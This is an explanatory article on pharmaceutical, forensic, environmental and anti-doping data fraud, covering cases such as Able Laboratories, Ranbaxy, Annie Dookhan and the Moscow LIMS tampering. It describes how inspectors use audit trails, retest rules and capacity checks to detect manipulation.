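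The FDA told companies that had relied on Panexcell to repeat their studies at another CRO. It also changed the ratings of approved generics from AB (interchangeable with the original) to BX (insufficient evidence of interchangeability). Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data* reported that more than 100 applications, and potentially 200, were downgraded after the Panexcell and Synchron findings.

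Some companies objected that earlier inspections and outside audits had found no problems. The FDA replied that past inspections offer little reassurance when someone intentionally manipulates data, and that its own analyses had found anomalies in the same applications. European inspectors had visited Synchron in 2005 and 2009, according to a chronology in the journal PM QM (2022), though the manipulation may have begun later.

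In the Synapse case, European regulators reviewed each medicine separately. They recommended suspending most of them because the companies had no adequate evidence from other sources.

In 2025 the FDA said that in vitro studies by Raptim Research, a contract research organization (CRO) in Mumbai, may have been falsified. *FDA uncovers ‘significant’ data integrity concerns at Indian CRO* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that companies had 30 days to respond and had to repeat these studies, which test products outside the body, elsewhere. *FDA Identifies Data Quality and Study Conduct Concerns With Raptim Research*, by the law firm Faegre Drinker, reports that the FDA decided case by case whether to accept data from Raptim's studies in volunteers.

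Ren's April 2026 presentation includes a case of copying between in vitro studies, again at an unnamed laboratory. Two companies had applied to sell versions of the same product, and the laboratory had measured for each company how much drug passed through donated skin. Curves for donor 15 in one study nearly matched curves for donor 8 in the other. Reviewers could compare the two studies because the FDA had both applications. The agency required both companies to repeat the work at other laboratories.

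## What do inspectors look for in a drug laboratory's computer records?

Reviewers found many of the false bioequivalence studies by spotting patterns in the reported blood levels. At a drug factory, inspectors can also examine the computer that controls the measuring instrument. They compare its records with what the company reported, looking for tests that somebody left out, repeated or altered.

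### From tablet to certificate

The 10 mg tablet from the earlier example needs at least 9.5 mg of the drug to pass. The analyst dissolves the tablet in 100 ml of liquid and places a small vial of the solution in the chromatograph. The instrument injects a little of the solution and records the detector's signal over time as a chromatogram. The software then draws a baseline under the drug's peak and calculates the area between the two, a step called integration.

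The analyst also injects a standard, a solution of known strength. Suppose a standard of 0.1 mg per ml gives an area of 50,000 and the tablet's solution gives 44,500. The tablet's solution then contains 0.089 mg per ml, so the tablet contains 8.9 mg and fails.

An analyst can turn this into 9.8 mg in several ways. The analyst can lower the baseline under the tablet's peak until its area reaches 49,000, or raise the baseline under the standard's peak until its area falls to about 45,400. The analyst can also type 110 ml instead of 100 ml into the calculation, or inject a solution made from a better tablet. All but the last should leave a trace in the records.

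| Step | What the records should contain | What could expose a change |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Original weights and volumes | The balance's printout differs from the weight in the calculation |
| Injection | User, date, time and instrument, including for aborted runs | An injection appears in no report |
| Chromatogram | The detector's original signal | The printout shows a different peak |
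| Integration | Baseline settings and each reprocessing, with a reason | Somebody treated one sample differently from the rest |
| Result | Every calculated value | The certificate gives only the last one |

The FDA also expects software to save the data after each injection, not at the end of a set. Otherwise an analyst could see a poor result and stop the run before the computer saved anything. The log should record aborted injections, and the laboratory should investigate them.

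### Why repeating a test works

A laboratory can release a bad batch without altering a chromatogram by repeating the test until it passes and reporting only that result. Suppose a batch of drug must contain at least 90% of the labelled amount but contains only 89%. If the test's random error has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the batch has a 16% chance of passing a single test. The chance of at least one pass is 58% in five tests and 82% in ten.

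The opposite rule, that a single failure condemns a batch, is also flawed because it would penalize laboratories for testing more. If a batch really contains 92%, each test has about a 2% chance of failing, but ten tests have a 21% chance of producing at least one failure.

### Barr Laboratories

Both problems came up in *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc.*, a case involving an American generic drug maker. The FDA had criticised the company's testing after inspections in 1989, 1991 and 1992. The US District Court for the District of New Jersey issued its opinion in February 1993.

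The government argued that a batch fails if any test result is outside its limits and the company cannot show that the result is invalid. Barr replied that one such result is not a failure until further testing confirms it. Judge Alfred Wolin called the government's position extreme, because one bad tablet in a million tested would cause a batch to fail. But he also found that Barr had released batches on the basis of selective data and, until recently, had not properly investigated failing results.

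Barr's newer procedure was more careful. When a chemical test failed and the laboratory found no error, two other analysts retested the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits, Barr released the batch.

This was far stricter than retesting without limit. For the batch that really contains 89%, it would raise the chance of release from 16% to at most 18%, assuming the three errors are independent. Wolin rejected it anyway, because it applied the same rule regardless of the product's history. It would also accept results of 89, 91 and 91, whose average is just above 90. One witness called it a gamble to assume the true value was 91, since the instrument could cause differences that small.

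Wolin held that a company must investigate before it retests, decide in advance when testing will stop, and judge the results together with everything else it knows about the batch. He set no fixed number of retests, but he would not accept releasing a batch when only half or two thirds of the results passed. An FDA inspector had testified that seven passes out of eight might be enough.

One of the batches he ordered Barr to recall shows why more testing does not always help. The tablets contained aspirin and codeine, and Barr had tested ten to see whether the drugs were evenly distributed. One had only 64.8% of the intended codeine. Barr tested 50 more, all of which passed, and released the batch. But the later results did not invalidate the first failure. The product had a history of uneven tablets, and Barr had no reason to think the first ten were unrepresentative.

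The judge ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it showed that its manufacturing processes for them were reliable. A later consent order required the company to report failing results to the FDA unless it had clearly documented a laboratory error, according to Pink Sheet.

BioPharm International, a trade publication, criticized the ruling, arguing that peculiar judicial conclusions and the FDA's response had turned a minor quality control problem into a major one. The calculation above partly supports this criticism, because Barr's newer rule would rarely have passed a clearly bad batch, though it would have been less reliable for batches just below the limit. Wolin's requirement to find out why a test failed seems sound either way, because a failing result may be the only sign of a fault that affects other batches.

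### When a retest is justified

The FDA calls a result outside the limits "out of specification". Its current guidance, *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), divides the investigation into two phases.

The first phase takes place in the laboratory. Suppose the tablet gives 8.9 mg. The analyst should keep the solution and tell a supervisor, who checks the method, the calculations, the raw data and the instrument. If they suspect a brief instrument fault, they can inject the same solution again. A result of 9.8 mg would be strong evidence of an instrument fault, while another 8.9 mg would suggest a problem with the solution or the tablet.

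If the investigation clearly identifies a laboratory error, such as a wrong dilution, the retest replaces the original result, which stays on file. An analyst who spills some of the solution should record the accident immediately. The analyst must not finish the test to see whether the result is good enough to keep, because the decision to discard it would then depend on the result.

If the laboratory finds no clear error, a second phase extends the investigation to the manufacturing process. This phase may include further testing, but the company must have set the maximum number of retests in advance. The FDA often wants a second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, to do some of the retests. If no error has been identified, the company cannot discard the first result because later retests passed, and it must consider all the results.

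Three of the FDA's examples, for a product with limits of 90% and 110%, show how this works:

| First result | Retests | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 90%, 91% | The average is 90%, but the retests tend to confirm that the drug is weak |
| 80% | 85%, 105% | The average is again 90%, but the results vary too much to rely on |
| 89.5% | Seven between 98.8% and 99.1% | The first result may not reflect the batch |

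In the third case, the seven results alone are not enough to release the batch, but the company might release it if a full investigation also finds nothing wrong with production and the other tests agree with the retests. The FDA also forbids companies from dismissing a chemical result merely because a statistical test labels it an outlier, since such a test can show that a result is unusual but not why.

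Averaging is legitimate when the method specifies it from the start. For example, a laboratory may inject the same solution three times and report the average as one result, but it may not wait until a result fails and then average it with others to get a pass.

An inspector can tell a justified retest from an unjustified one by the order of events in the records. A justified retest follows an investigation that found a reason for it, while an unjustified one is explained only after the sample passes, if at all. Laboratory errors should be fairly rare, so a laboratory that blames most of its failures on them either has poor analysts or is using error as an excuse to dismiss valid results.

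### Following one morning's injections

Imagine that a company's report on batch 217 contains one standard and one tablet result. The inspector asks for every injection the instrument made that morning and gets this list:

| No. | Time | File name | Folder | Result | In report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 | Standard | Batch 217 | 0.1 mg per ml | Yes |
| 2 | 09:20 | Equilibration | Test | 8.9 mg | No |
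| 3 | 09:40 | File missing | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| 4 | 10:00 | Tablet 1 | Batch 217 | 9.8 mg | Yes |

**Unreported and trial runs.** The second injection is the most serious problem. Laboratories need to check that a chromatograph is stable before using it, normally by injecting a standard several times, but this file contains a tablet result. If the tablet came from batch 217, the analyst may have seen the batch's result before the official test, under a harmless file name. The FDA prohibits using actual samples in such runs to disguise testing into compliance. Any sample used for the stability check should be well characterised and come from a different batch, and a written procedure should explain the choice.

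An inspector who finds a folder named "Test" needs to open the files and compare their peaks, dates and sample weights with those of the reported runs. The name alone does not prove manipulation, since laboratories also test software and train staff.

Inspectors look for missing files, such as a third injection that has no file. The FDA's *Guide to Inspections of Pharmaceutical Quality Control Laboratories* (1993) tells them to expect consecutive injections in consecutive files with consecutive times, and a written justification for every deletion. A gap could mean that an air bubble ruined a run or that the tablet failed again. The inspector can check the computer's recycle bin, backup copies and the log of deleted or renamed files.

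The fourth injection passed, so the inspector checks how the software calculated its peak area. If somebody re-integrated the peak by redrawing the baseline, the log should contain the old and new settings and the reason for the change. The inspector can then apply the new settings to the standard and to other samples. A correction that improves every peak in the same way may be sensible, but one that changes only the failing tablet's result needs a much better explanation.

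**Shared logins.** Suppose six analysts share the password to an account called "Lab", and the log shows that the missing file was deleted from that account. The inspector can show that somebody deleted it but not who. The FDA therefore accepts shared accounts only for viewing data. It also recommends that the system administrator, who can alter files and settings, not be someone responsible for the results.

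Analysts who can set the computer's clock can backdate a test. An inspector may be able to detect this from the file numbers, which keep rising while the dates go backwards. An inspector can also check records that the clock does not control. For example, the balance may have printed a weight on a different day, or the sample may have arrived after its supposed test. The 1993 guide recommends comparing test dates with the dates when each sample should have been in the laboratory.

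**Printouts.** A printed chromatogram shows one version of the result. The analyst may have printed it after several attempts at integration, or printed only part of the trace. The FDA therefore requires laboratories to keep the electronic original when the instrument produces a file that users can reprocess. If a balance only prints a slip of paper, the slip is the original record.

FDA inspectors have found evidence outside the computer as well, including test readings on desk calendars and on loose sheets from which analysts copied only the good results into their notebooks. The guide also warns about records in which analysts repeatedly weigh out exactly the same amount to the microgram (a millionth of a gram), because real weighing is rarely that consistent.

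### Able Laboratories

Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in Cranbury, New Jersey, passed several FDA inspections before the agency discovered that it was falsifying data on a large scale, according to the chromatography magazine LCGC (2025). The US government alleged in its criminal charges that the conspiracy began in about 1999 (court papers published by the US Department of Justice).

The scheme began to fail in early 2005, when Able recalled several products because of improper laboratory practices. It told the FDA and began an internal review. Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Able suspends manufacturing, recalls all products* (2005) reports that the company then stopped production and recalled all its products. Four FDA inspectors arrived on 2 May and finished on 1 July, after 29 days of inspection.

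The inspectors found that when a sample failed a test, Able's staff routinely took a new sample, injected the old one again or reprocessed the data. Able had also left failing results out of the annual reports it sent to the FDA. BioWorld quoted the inspectors as writing, "Only passing data points were submitted."

Able's chromatography software kept an audit trail from the time the company installed the software, and nobody could switch the trail off, so inspectors could follow the manipulation step by step. Able's quality unit, which decided whether to release each batch, had not reviewed the electronic data or the audit trails. LCGC's *How Able Are You* describes this as a systematic failure across the laboratories that affected data in seven applications to sell generic drugs.

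The paper records were no more reliable. Six former quality control employees pleaded guilty. In their plea agreements they described a "secret project", directed from the top of the company, to forge data in laboratory notebooks and win FDA approval, according to Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* (2007). An inspector who compared the notebooks only with the final reports might have found them consistent, because the same people wrote both.

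The company recalled 3,184 batches, withdrew the seven applications and decided to sell its businesses rather than resume manufacturing, according to Pink Sheet's *Able Labs To Withdraw Seven ANDAs; Data Integrity Concerns Cited*. Its former vice president of quality control and regulatory affairs received an 18-month prison sentence, according to RAPS, a professional body for regulatory staff. In 2012 the FDA barred him and three colleagues from the industry for five years, as Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA debars four QC officials over Able Labs recall scandal* (2012) reports.

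Able is strong evidence for both the value and the limits of an audit trail. The log existed during the years when the company was passing inspections, but it became useful only when somebody read it. The FDA now expects the people who review a test record to review its log of changes at the same time, which means before the batch leaves the factory if they must review the data by then.

### Ranbaxy

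Much of the deception at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy concerned when it tested samples and how it stored them. A manufacturer sets a drug's expiry date by keeping samples at a controlled temperature and humidity and testing them at intervals, for example after 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. If the drug slowly breaks down, the results should show it.

Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to federal felonies in May 2013. It admitted that the company had tested some batches weeks or months after the dates it gave the FDA. The company had run some tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, when they should have been months apart. It had also kept some samples in a refrigerator, where many drugs break down more slowly.

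A chromatogram from a stability test can be genuine while its metadata is false. If an analyst produced the results labelled "3 months" and "12 months" on the same afternoon, the "12 months" result is not evidence of shelf life. Comparing the dates in the reports with those in the instrument files would reveal this, but checking the digits or the baseline would not.

The case began when Dinesh Thakur, a Ranbaxy executive who had examined the company's data in an internal review in 2004, contacted the FDA in 2005. In September 2008 the agency blocked imports of more than 30 of the company's drugs from two Indian factories, at Dewas and Paonta Sahib. In 2009 it said that the Paonta Sahib site had falsified data in drug applications, and stopped reviewing applications that relied on the site's data.

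In 2012, Ranbaxy accepted a court-supervised agreement to correct its practices, and in 2013 it agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Less than a year later, the FDA found that laboratory staff at another Ranbaxy factory, in Toansa, had retested materials that failed until they got acceptable results, and had not reported or investigated the failures.

### A clinical trial without its log

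Audit trails matter just as much when people make the measurements. In late 2024 the FDA sent a warning letter to Applied Therapeutics, which had tested the drug govorestat in children with galactosaemia, a rare disease in which the body cannot process a sugar found in milk. A contractor had deleted electronic data on the trial's outcomes, along with their audit trails.

A surviving table of scores cannot replace such a log. Suppose the table gives a child's movement a score of 4. The doctor may have entered 4 during the visit, or entered 2 and changed it to 4 after seeing which treatment the child had received. The table would look the same in either case. Losing the log removes the evidence the sponsor would need to prove that no one changed a score, but it does not show that someone did, because a contractor can delete files by mistake.

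### What the records cannot show

An inspector can learn little from an audit trail that the laboratory switched off. A gap in the log may still show when this happened, and investigators have sometimes recovered deleted logs, as they did with the Moscow anti-doping database. But if the trail was never on, there may be nothing to recover. In that case the laboratory has broken the rules, but its results may still be true.

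Stand-alone instruments are another weak point. A networked chromatograph sends its files to a central server that the analyst may not control. An older instrument may store them only on the computer beside it, where the analyst can sometimes delete or rename them. Inspectors must examine each of these computers separately, and they may not know that one exists. Equipment logbooks and repair invoices can help them find it. An instrument that appears in those records but in none of the test reports is worth inspecting.

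The hardest fraud to find happens before the measurement. An analyst can dissolve a tablet from a good batch, label the vial with a bad batch's number, and inject it once under a personal login with every log switched on. The chromatogram will be genuine and the integration correct. As with the swapped plasma in the bioequivalence studies, the computer accurately records what was in the vial but not where it came from. To detect the swap, the inspector would have to test retained tablets from the suspect batch or find a witness.

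## When is a laboratory's output too great to be real?

Dry-labbing means reporting results for samples that nobody analysed. It saves much more time than swapping a vial, which still requires the analyst to run a real test. Each invented result may look ordinary, but the total may be more than the staff and instruments could have produced.

### The capacity check

An investigator can calculate the most that a laboratory could have produced:

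maximum results = (working time ÷ minimum time per test) × number of instruments

A chromatograph with a 20-minute run can complete at most 72 runs a day, but not all of those runs are samples. If the laboratory uses 12 runs for standards and for blanks, which contain none of the substance being measured, 60 remain. If it runs every sample twice, one instrument can test only 30 samples a day. A report of 40 would need an explanation, even though 40 is well below 72.

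A laboratory's output is limited by its slowest step, which may be manual work. If an analyst prepares samples one at a time and needs at least 15 minutes to weigh and dissolve each, the analyst can prepare no more than 32 in an eight-hour day, however many instruments are free. The investigator should calculate this limit from the fastest time a competent analyst can manage, because many honest analysts work faster than average.

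The check cannot detect dry-labbing when the reported total is below the limit. An analyst who could test 32 samples might test 10, invent 15 more results and report 25.

### Annie Dookhan's output

The Hinton laboratory in Boston identified suspected drugs for the Massachusetts police. A primary chemist normally did quick chemical tests on a sample and put a little of it in a vial. A second chemist then analyzed the vial's contents with a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer, which separates substances and identifies them from their fragments. Annie Dookhan joined the laboratory in November 2003. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Investigation of the Drug Laboratory at the William A. Hinton State Laboratory* (2014) compared the number of samples she handled as primary chemist with the next most productive chemist's total.

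| Period | Dookhan | Next most productive chemist |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 8,391 | 3,640 a year on average |
| 2005 | 8,777 | 3,640 a year on average |
| January to June 2009 | 2,586 | 1,584 |
| 2010 | 6,466 | 3,329 |

Dookhan averaged about 700 samples a month in 2004 and 2005. Her supervisor, Charles Salemi, considered 150 to 350 acceptable. If Dookhan and her colleague each worked 230 eight-hour days in 2005, Dookhan had less than 13 minutes for each sample and her colleague had about 30. These figures were a good reason to watch her work, but proving that her output was impossible would require a measured minimum time for the tests.

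In June 2009, the US Supreme Court's *Melendez-Diaz* decision required forensic drug chemists to testify in court about their results. The laboratory's output fell sharply afterward. Dookhan's fell too, but by December had recovered to 617 samples, her highest monthly total of the year. In 2010 she spent at least 201.5 hours on court appearances, about five working weeks, and still reported nearly twice as many samples as anyone else.

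She later admitted to dry-labbing. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Bridgeman vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), she grouped samples from different cases that looked alike, tested a few, and reported results for all of them. She said she had done this for two or three years before she stopped testing in 2011. But her lead over her colleagues was even larger in 2004 and 2005. The totals alone cannot show whether she started earlier than she admitted, took other shortcuts, or just worked fast in those years.

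Her results were less unusual than her output. The share of her samples that tested negative was in the middle of the range for the laboratory's chemists, so a check of that share would have missed her.

### Honest reasons for a high count

**Easy samples.** Another Hinton chemist once tested 595 samples in a month, but 525 of them were marijuana, which is quick to identify. Dookhan's 902 samples in March 2004 included only 384 of marijuana. If a marijuana sample takes 5 minutes and any other sample takes 25, that chemist's month would require 73 hours of work and Dookhan's would require 248, far more than the 184 hours in 23 eight-hour days. But if the non-marijuana samples took only 15 minutes each, Dookhan's month would require 162 hours, which is possible. An investigator needs to time each kind of test before calling a total impossible.

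Batching can make real output look impossible. An analyst can load 72 vials into a chromatograph and let it run overnight. Dividing an eight-hour shift by 72 gives less than seven minutes per sample, but the instrument ran most of the samples after the analyst went home. Analysts can also run quick colour tests on many samples side by side. A single run may produce many results, so 72 runs that each measure 60 pollutants give 4,320 results.

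**Shared credit.** If four people each prepare 15 samples a day and one chemist signs all the reports, the database may credit that chemist with all 60. Monthly totals can also include samples that nobody claimed to have tested. The records listed 87 of Dookhan's 617 samples in December 2009 as "not tested". There were legitimate reasons for leaving samples untested, such as the end of a court case.

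If the police seize 100 similar bags of powder, a chemist may legitimately test ten at random and draw a conclusion about the rest. If only 75 of the bags contained heroin, all ten would test positive less than 5% of the time. Ten positive tests are therefore good evidence that most of the bags contain heroin, but not that all do. The chemist must report how many bags were tested and how certain the conclusion is. Dookhan, however, mixed samples from different cases and falsely reported that she had tested each one.

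### Praise and warnings

Hinton had a growing backlog, and a chemist who tested twice as many samples as anyone else seemed to be helping to reduce it. Two employees later told the state police that the public health department, which ran the laboratory, had ignored problems because it was "enamored" with her productivity. Managers attributed her output to efficiency and unpaid overtime. They might have tested that explanation against records of when she entered and left the building.

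Elisabeth O'Brien, who supervised the evidence office, alerted Salemi to Dookhan's numbers in December 2009. Salemi thought Dookhan was rushing and suggested moving a senior chemist into her room. His superior, Julianne Nassif, refused and ordered an audit of one month's paperwork. The auditors found only missing entries because they did not look at the underlying test data. One of the samples they audited had shown no cocaine in its first two runs on the confirmatory instrument and a very strong sign of it in the third.

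Another chemist, Michael Lawler, secretly monitored her chemicals and discarded microscope slides to see whether she was doing the slow crystal tests for cocaine. An analyst who claims 100 tests should have used enough supplies for 100, so the materials used provide a check on capacity. He took his suspicions to the chemists' union, where an official warned him against defaming a colleague.

Daniel Renczkowski noticed that Dookhan's preliminary results differed unusually often from those of the confirmatory instrument. He had also seen her prepare dozens of unlabelled vials at once. These observations seem more incriminating than her totals, since skill does not easily explain high output combined with frequent mismatches. In the spring of 2011, he and another chemist reported that she had forged their initials on laboratory records. Salemi again attributed her conduct to rushing, at least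 in Renczkowski's case.

The second chemist's test offered limited protection because Dookhan prepared the vials. When the instrument's result did not match her finding, the laboratory returned the vial to her, and she admitted that she had sometimes tampered with vials to get the result she expected. She had also fabricated data from a routine check of the instrument.

### How the laboratory caught her

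The discovery came from the records of who had each sample. On 16 June 2011, when an evidence officer entered results into the laboratory's database, the database failed to fill in Dookhan's name as the chemist. O'Brien found that Dookhan had 90 samples that nobody had assigned to her. On 20 June, the managers saw blank spaces in the logbook where an evidence officer should have signed for the transfer. By the next day, somebody had filled them in with the initials of an officer who had been absent in the meantime.

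Nassif and her superior told nobody outside the building for more than five months. Dookhan continued testing some samples and testified in court 32 more times. She resigned in March 2012. The state police took over the laboratory that July, and two employees told them about her within days. She confessed in August, pleaded guilty in 2013 and received a prison sentence of three to five years.

Her work may have affected more than 40,000 cases. She said she might not be able to tell which samples she had tested properly. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court had therefore ruled that defendants did not have to prove misconduct in their own cases if she had signed the drug certificate before their conviction. In 2017 it refused to dismiss all the remaining cases at once, but told prosecutors to drop those they would not or could not retry. The court's *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over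 21,000 Cases Affected by the Breach* (2017) put the number of dismissals at 21,587.

The Inspector General concluded that Dookhan was the only chemist at Hinton who committed misconduct. The law firm Wood & Nathanson's *Emails reveal new evidence of misconduct at Hinton Drug Laboratory* disputes this, citing the office's internal emails.

### What re-testing showed

The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General's *Supplemental Report Regarding the Hinton Drug Laboratory* (2016) describes how an independent laboratory re-tested 609 stored samples.

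| Finding on re-testing | Samples |
|---|---|
| Same substance as Hinton reported | 551 |
| Same substance, plus others | 34 |
| Same substance, but only one of two methods detected it | 6 |
| A different controlled substance | 7 |
| No controlled substance | 11 |

The last two rows make up 3% of the total, but this is not an estimate of how often Dookhan was wrong. The samples came from all the laboratory's chemists, and the office had chosen them because repeated runs had given inconsistent results. It had already excluded 739 samples because a handheld scanner had confirmed their reported contents. Both choices made errors more likely in the remaining group. However, a dry-labbed sample would not have entered the group if its vial had given the expected answer the first time.

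Some of the 18 discrepancies may be innocent. One may have been a typing error in the name of the drug, and one sample of tablets may have degraded in storage. Others show the danger of judging a drug by its appearance. In two cases, blue tablets had the markings of oxycodone, a strong opioid, and Hinton reported them as oxycodone. Re-testing found tramadol, a different opioid, which Hinton's own instrument had also detected on the first run.

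Re-testing shows whether a result was correct, not whether anyone did the original test. If a chemist tests two of ten similar bags, reports cocaine in all ten, and all ten do contain it, every re-test will match the report even though eight of the results were fabricated.

### Environmental laboratories

Pollution-testing laboratories face a similar temptation because they compete on price. Tinsley (1999), in *Laboratory Fraud*, a review by the US Environmental Protection Agency's Office of Inspector General, reported that the number of environmental laboratories had fallen from 1,200 to fewer than 900 as the market shrank. One laboratory official said he had lost work to companies whose bids were below his direct costs. A very low price may mean that a laboratory has idle instruments and wants work, or that it does not plan to do all the tests.

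The review began after a company disclosed problems with its own data. The EPA identified potential fraud in analyses going back to 1991, which could have affected thousands of projects. The greatest danger was that the laboratory might have reported hazardous chemicals as absent when they were present.

This kind of fraud can involve copying an old calibration to save time instead of measuring standards to set the instrument's scale. In the earlier example, 12 of the 72 daily runs went to standards and blanks. A laboratory that skipped them could test 72 samples once each instead of 60, or 20% more. A capacity check that counted only total runs would miss this.

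Tinsley recounts two simple checks that an EPA working group suggested in 1990. Reviewers can look for identical calibration data, since two genuine calibrations should differ at least slightly. They can also compare dates to check that the laboratory extracted each sample before analysing it. This comparison can expose a reset clock.

The review also recommends adapting a 1997 guide by a California military group that includes audits of electronic data. As in a drug laboratory, an auditor can check that each reported sample has an original file. Recalculating the results from the raw signal may reveal an altered calibration. The guide also suggests splitting samples between laboratories and sending samples whose contents the auditor already knows. These checks are useful against dry-labbing if the laboratory does not recognise them, because a laboratory that skips the test has to guess the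 answer.

Data falsification has continued, including in government laboratories. In 2021, the US Geological Survey acknowledged that an analyst at its National Water Quality Laboratory had falsified thousands of results (Doyle, 2024, *Auditors warn USGS labs remain exposed to cheating*). The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* describes a contractor whose manipulation made the data from 95 air-filter samples unusable.

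Officials may already have relied on fraudulent results by the time the fraud is found, so they need to be told. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Has Not Implemented Adequate Management Procedures* (2014) found that the agency was not ensuring that users of fraudulent data learned of the fraud.

### Yvonne Woods

Yvonne "Missy" Woods, a DNA scientist at the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (CBI) for 29 years, was also known for high output. Colleagues called her a "star analyst", and she was praised for years as one of the laboratory's busiest scientists, according to Voice Media Group's *Colorado Legal System Prepares to Untie Knot Created by Disgraced CBI Analyst*.

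A co-worker questioned her testing in 2014. In 2018, after she was accused of manipulating data, the CBI suspended her from criminal cases but reinstated her after a review, The Colorado Sun reports. Her managers also required her to seek counselling, according to Colorado Politics' *State crime lab debacle had earlier warnings of misconduct* (2024).

In September 2023, an intern found an anomaly in Woods's past work while studying whether certain swabs in sexual assault kits were scientifically useful. By 29 September the laboratory had noted more than 30 cases, according to the Colorado Bureau of Investigation's *Report of Investigation* (2024). Unlike routine review, a study of this kind looks at similar tests from many cases, which can reveal a pattern that is invisible in a single file.

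The CBI found that Woods had taken shortcuts and then altered, deleted or omitted data to hide them, according to Denver7's *CBI let golden child scientist mishandle DNA testing for years report says*. Deleting a single reading can save a lot of work. If DNA appears in the blank sample that laboratories run alongside the evidence, for example, the analyst may have to repeat the test, but an analyst who deletes the reading can move on to the next case. A capacity check might miss this because most of the testing is real, but a search for missing readings could find it.

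KSL's *Colorado crime lab scientist accused of tainting DNA data* reports that the CBI had identified 652 affected cases from 2008 to 2023 in its review of her past work and was still examining cases back to 1994. The count later reached about 1,000, according to KOAA's *CBI completes internal affairs investigation into former forensic scientist*. One lawyer has argued that her misconduct led to his client's wrongful murder conviction.

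Woods's lawyer said the investigation supported her statement that she had never created or reported a false DNA match, according to KRDO's *Colorado Bureau of Investigation investigation finds former DNA scientist altered data* (2024). Even if that is true, her reports could still be unreliable, because omitting a weak trace of DNA could hide evidence that somebody else was at the scene without creating a false match.

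## How was the alteration of the Moscow anti-doping database proved?

Yvonne Woods deleted readings from individual tests to hide her shortcuts. In Moscow, somebody altered an entire laboratory's database, setting back the computer's clock and deleting logs to hide the changes. The fullest account of the evidence is *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020), an award by three arbitrators at the Court of Arbitration for Sport. WADA coordinates the fight against doping in sport worldwide, and RUSADA is its Russian counterpart.

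### Two copies of one database

The Moscow laboratory tested athletes' urine and tracked the samples and results in a database called a laboratory information management system (LIMS). In 2016, Richard McLaren, whom WADA had appointed to investigate, reported that the laboratory was protecting Russian athletes who doped. When a screening test suggested a banned substance, a deputy sports minister could order the laboratory to "save" the athlete. The laboratory then stopped testing the sample, reported it to WADA as negative, and falsified the result in the LIMS.

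In October 2017, a whistleblower gave WADA an extract from the LIMS covering samples from January 2012 to August 2015. This "2015 copy" contained suspicious screening results that the laboratory had never reported or followed up. To find out which were real positives, WADA wanted the database itself and the instrument files behind it. WADA had declared RUSADA non-compliant with the anti-doping rules in 2015, and in September 2018 it reinstated the agency on condition that WADA received authentic data by the end of the year.

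WADA's first team arrived on 17 December 2018 but left without the data because the two sides could not agree on access. A second team copied more than 23 terabytes between 10 and 17 January 2019, including the database as it then stood (the "2019 copy").

The differences between the two copies proved that at least one had changed, but not which one, and RUSADA argued that the whistleblower's copy was unreliable. WADA's investigators and two forensic experts from the University of Lausanne therefore also searched the Moscow disks for traces of tampering.

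### What happened on the servers

Most of the sequence was not in dispute. RUSADA's witnesses found the same traces as WADA's experts, and the laboratory's system administrator, Evgeniy Mochalov, admitted in a written statement that he had set back the clock, deleted files and log entries, and replaced the database. He said he was keeping the system stable. The panel found that the following had happened:

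| Date | Activity on the laboratory's computers |
|---|---|
| 17 December 2018 | Setting the LIMS clock back to 12 November 2015, then deleting and creating files |
| | Deleting at least 450 database backups made in 2016, and overwriting the disk's free space with zeros |
| | Setting the clock back to 11 August 2015 and formatting a second disk |
| | Deleting the log entries that recorded these commands |
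| 1–9 January 2019 | Deleting 19,982 files and folders from the LIMS server, the instrument computers and their recycle bins |
| 8 January | Setting the clock back to 23 May 2015, replacing the database with an earlier version, and deleting 632 database files |
| 9 January | Deleting the databases for 2008 to 2011 |
| 10 January | Deleting another 238 files as WADA's second team arrived |
| 16 January | Setting back the clock on a separate server, formatting one of its disks and overwriting free space on another, while WADA's team was copying the data |

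WADA had reported that 623 database files were deleted on 8 January, so one of the two figures probably has its digits reversed.

Because the clock had been set back, any change to a file appeared to date from 2015. WADA noted that Grigory Rodchenkov, who later exposed the doping scheme, still ran the laboratory in August 2015 and had only just resigned by 12 November. The false dates therefore made it look as if the files had been changed while he was in charge or just after he left.

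A false date is convincing only if it is consistent with everything else on the disk. Russian officials blamed a system error for one of the December clock changes, but WADA's experts found the command that had changed the clock. They also recovered deleted scripts that exported tables from the database and imported them again while the clock was set back, which gave the tables earlier dates.

When the administrator tried to restore the correct date on 8 January, he confused the day with the month and set the clock to 1 August 2019. Anything the computer saved before he corrected this would have carried a date more than six months after WADA copied the disk.

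### Recovering deleted files

When a user deletes a file, the computer usually removes only the entry that records where the file is on the disk. The contents stay there until the computer reuses the space. Carving means searching the disk for these leftovers and rebuilding files from them.

Carving cannot recover deleted files once the free space they occupied has been overwritten with zeros. The 450 backups deleted on 17 December were probably lost this way, since the zeros were written to the same disk. The old database survived the overwriting because it had not yet been deleted. When the administrator replaced it three weeks later, parts of it stayed on the disk, and WADA's experts carved them out. They recovered the tables of screening results and confirmation tests, and a log of what each user had done in the database. This log was equivalent to the audit trails that inspectors read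 at drug factories.

WADA said the carved tables supported the 2015 copy in every case where it showed a suspicious result that was missing from the 2019 copy.

The experts also recovered two deleted backups, dated 6 and 9 January 2019. WADA said that the first agreed with the 2015 copy and the second with the 2019 copy, so somebody had removed the evidence within those three days. It gave three examples:

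| Sample | Backup of 6 January | Backup of 9 January |
|---|---|---|
| Track and field athlete, 2013 | Testosterone ratio above 4 to 1 | Ratio of 2.3 to 1 |
| Skater, 2012 | Confirmed finding of furosemide | No finding |
| Curler, 2013 | Confirmed testosterone ratio above 7 to 1 | No confirmed finding |

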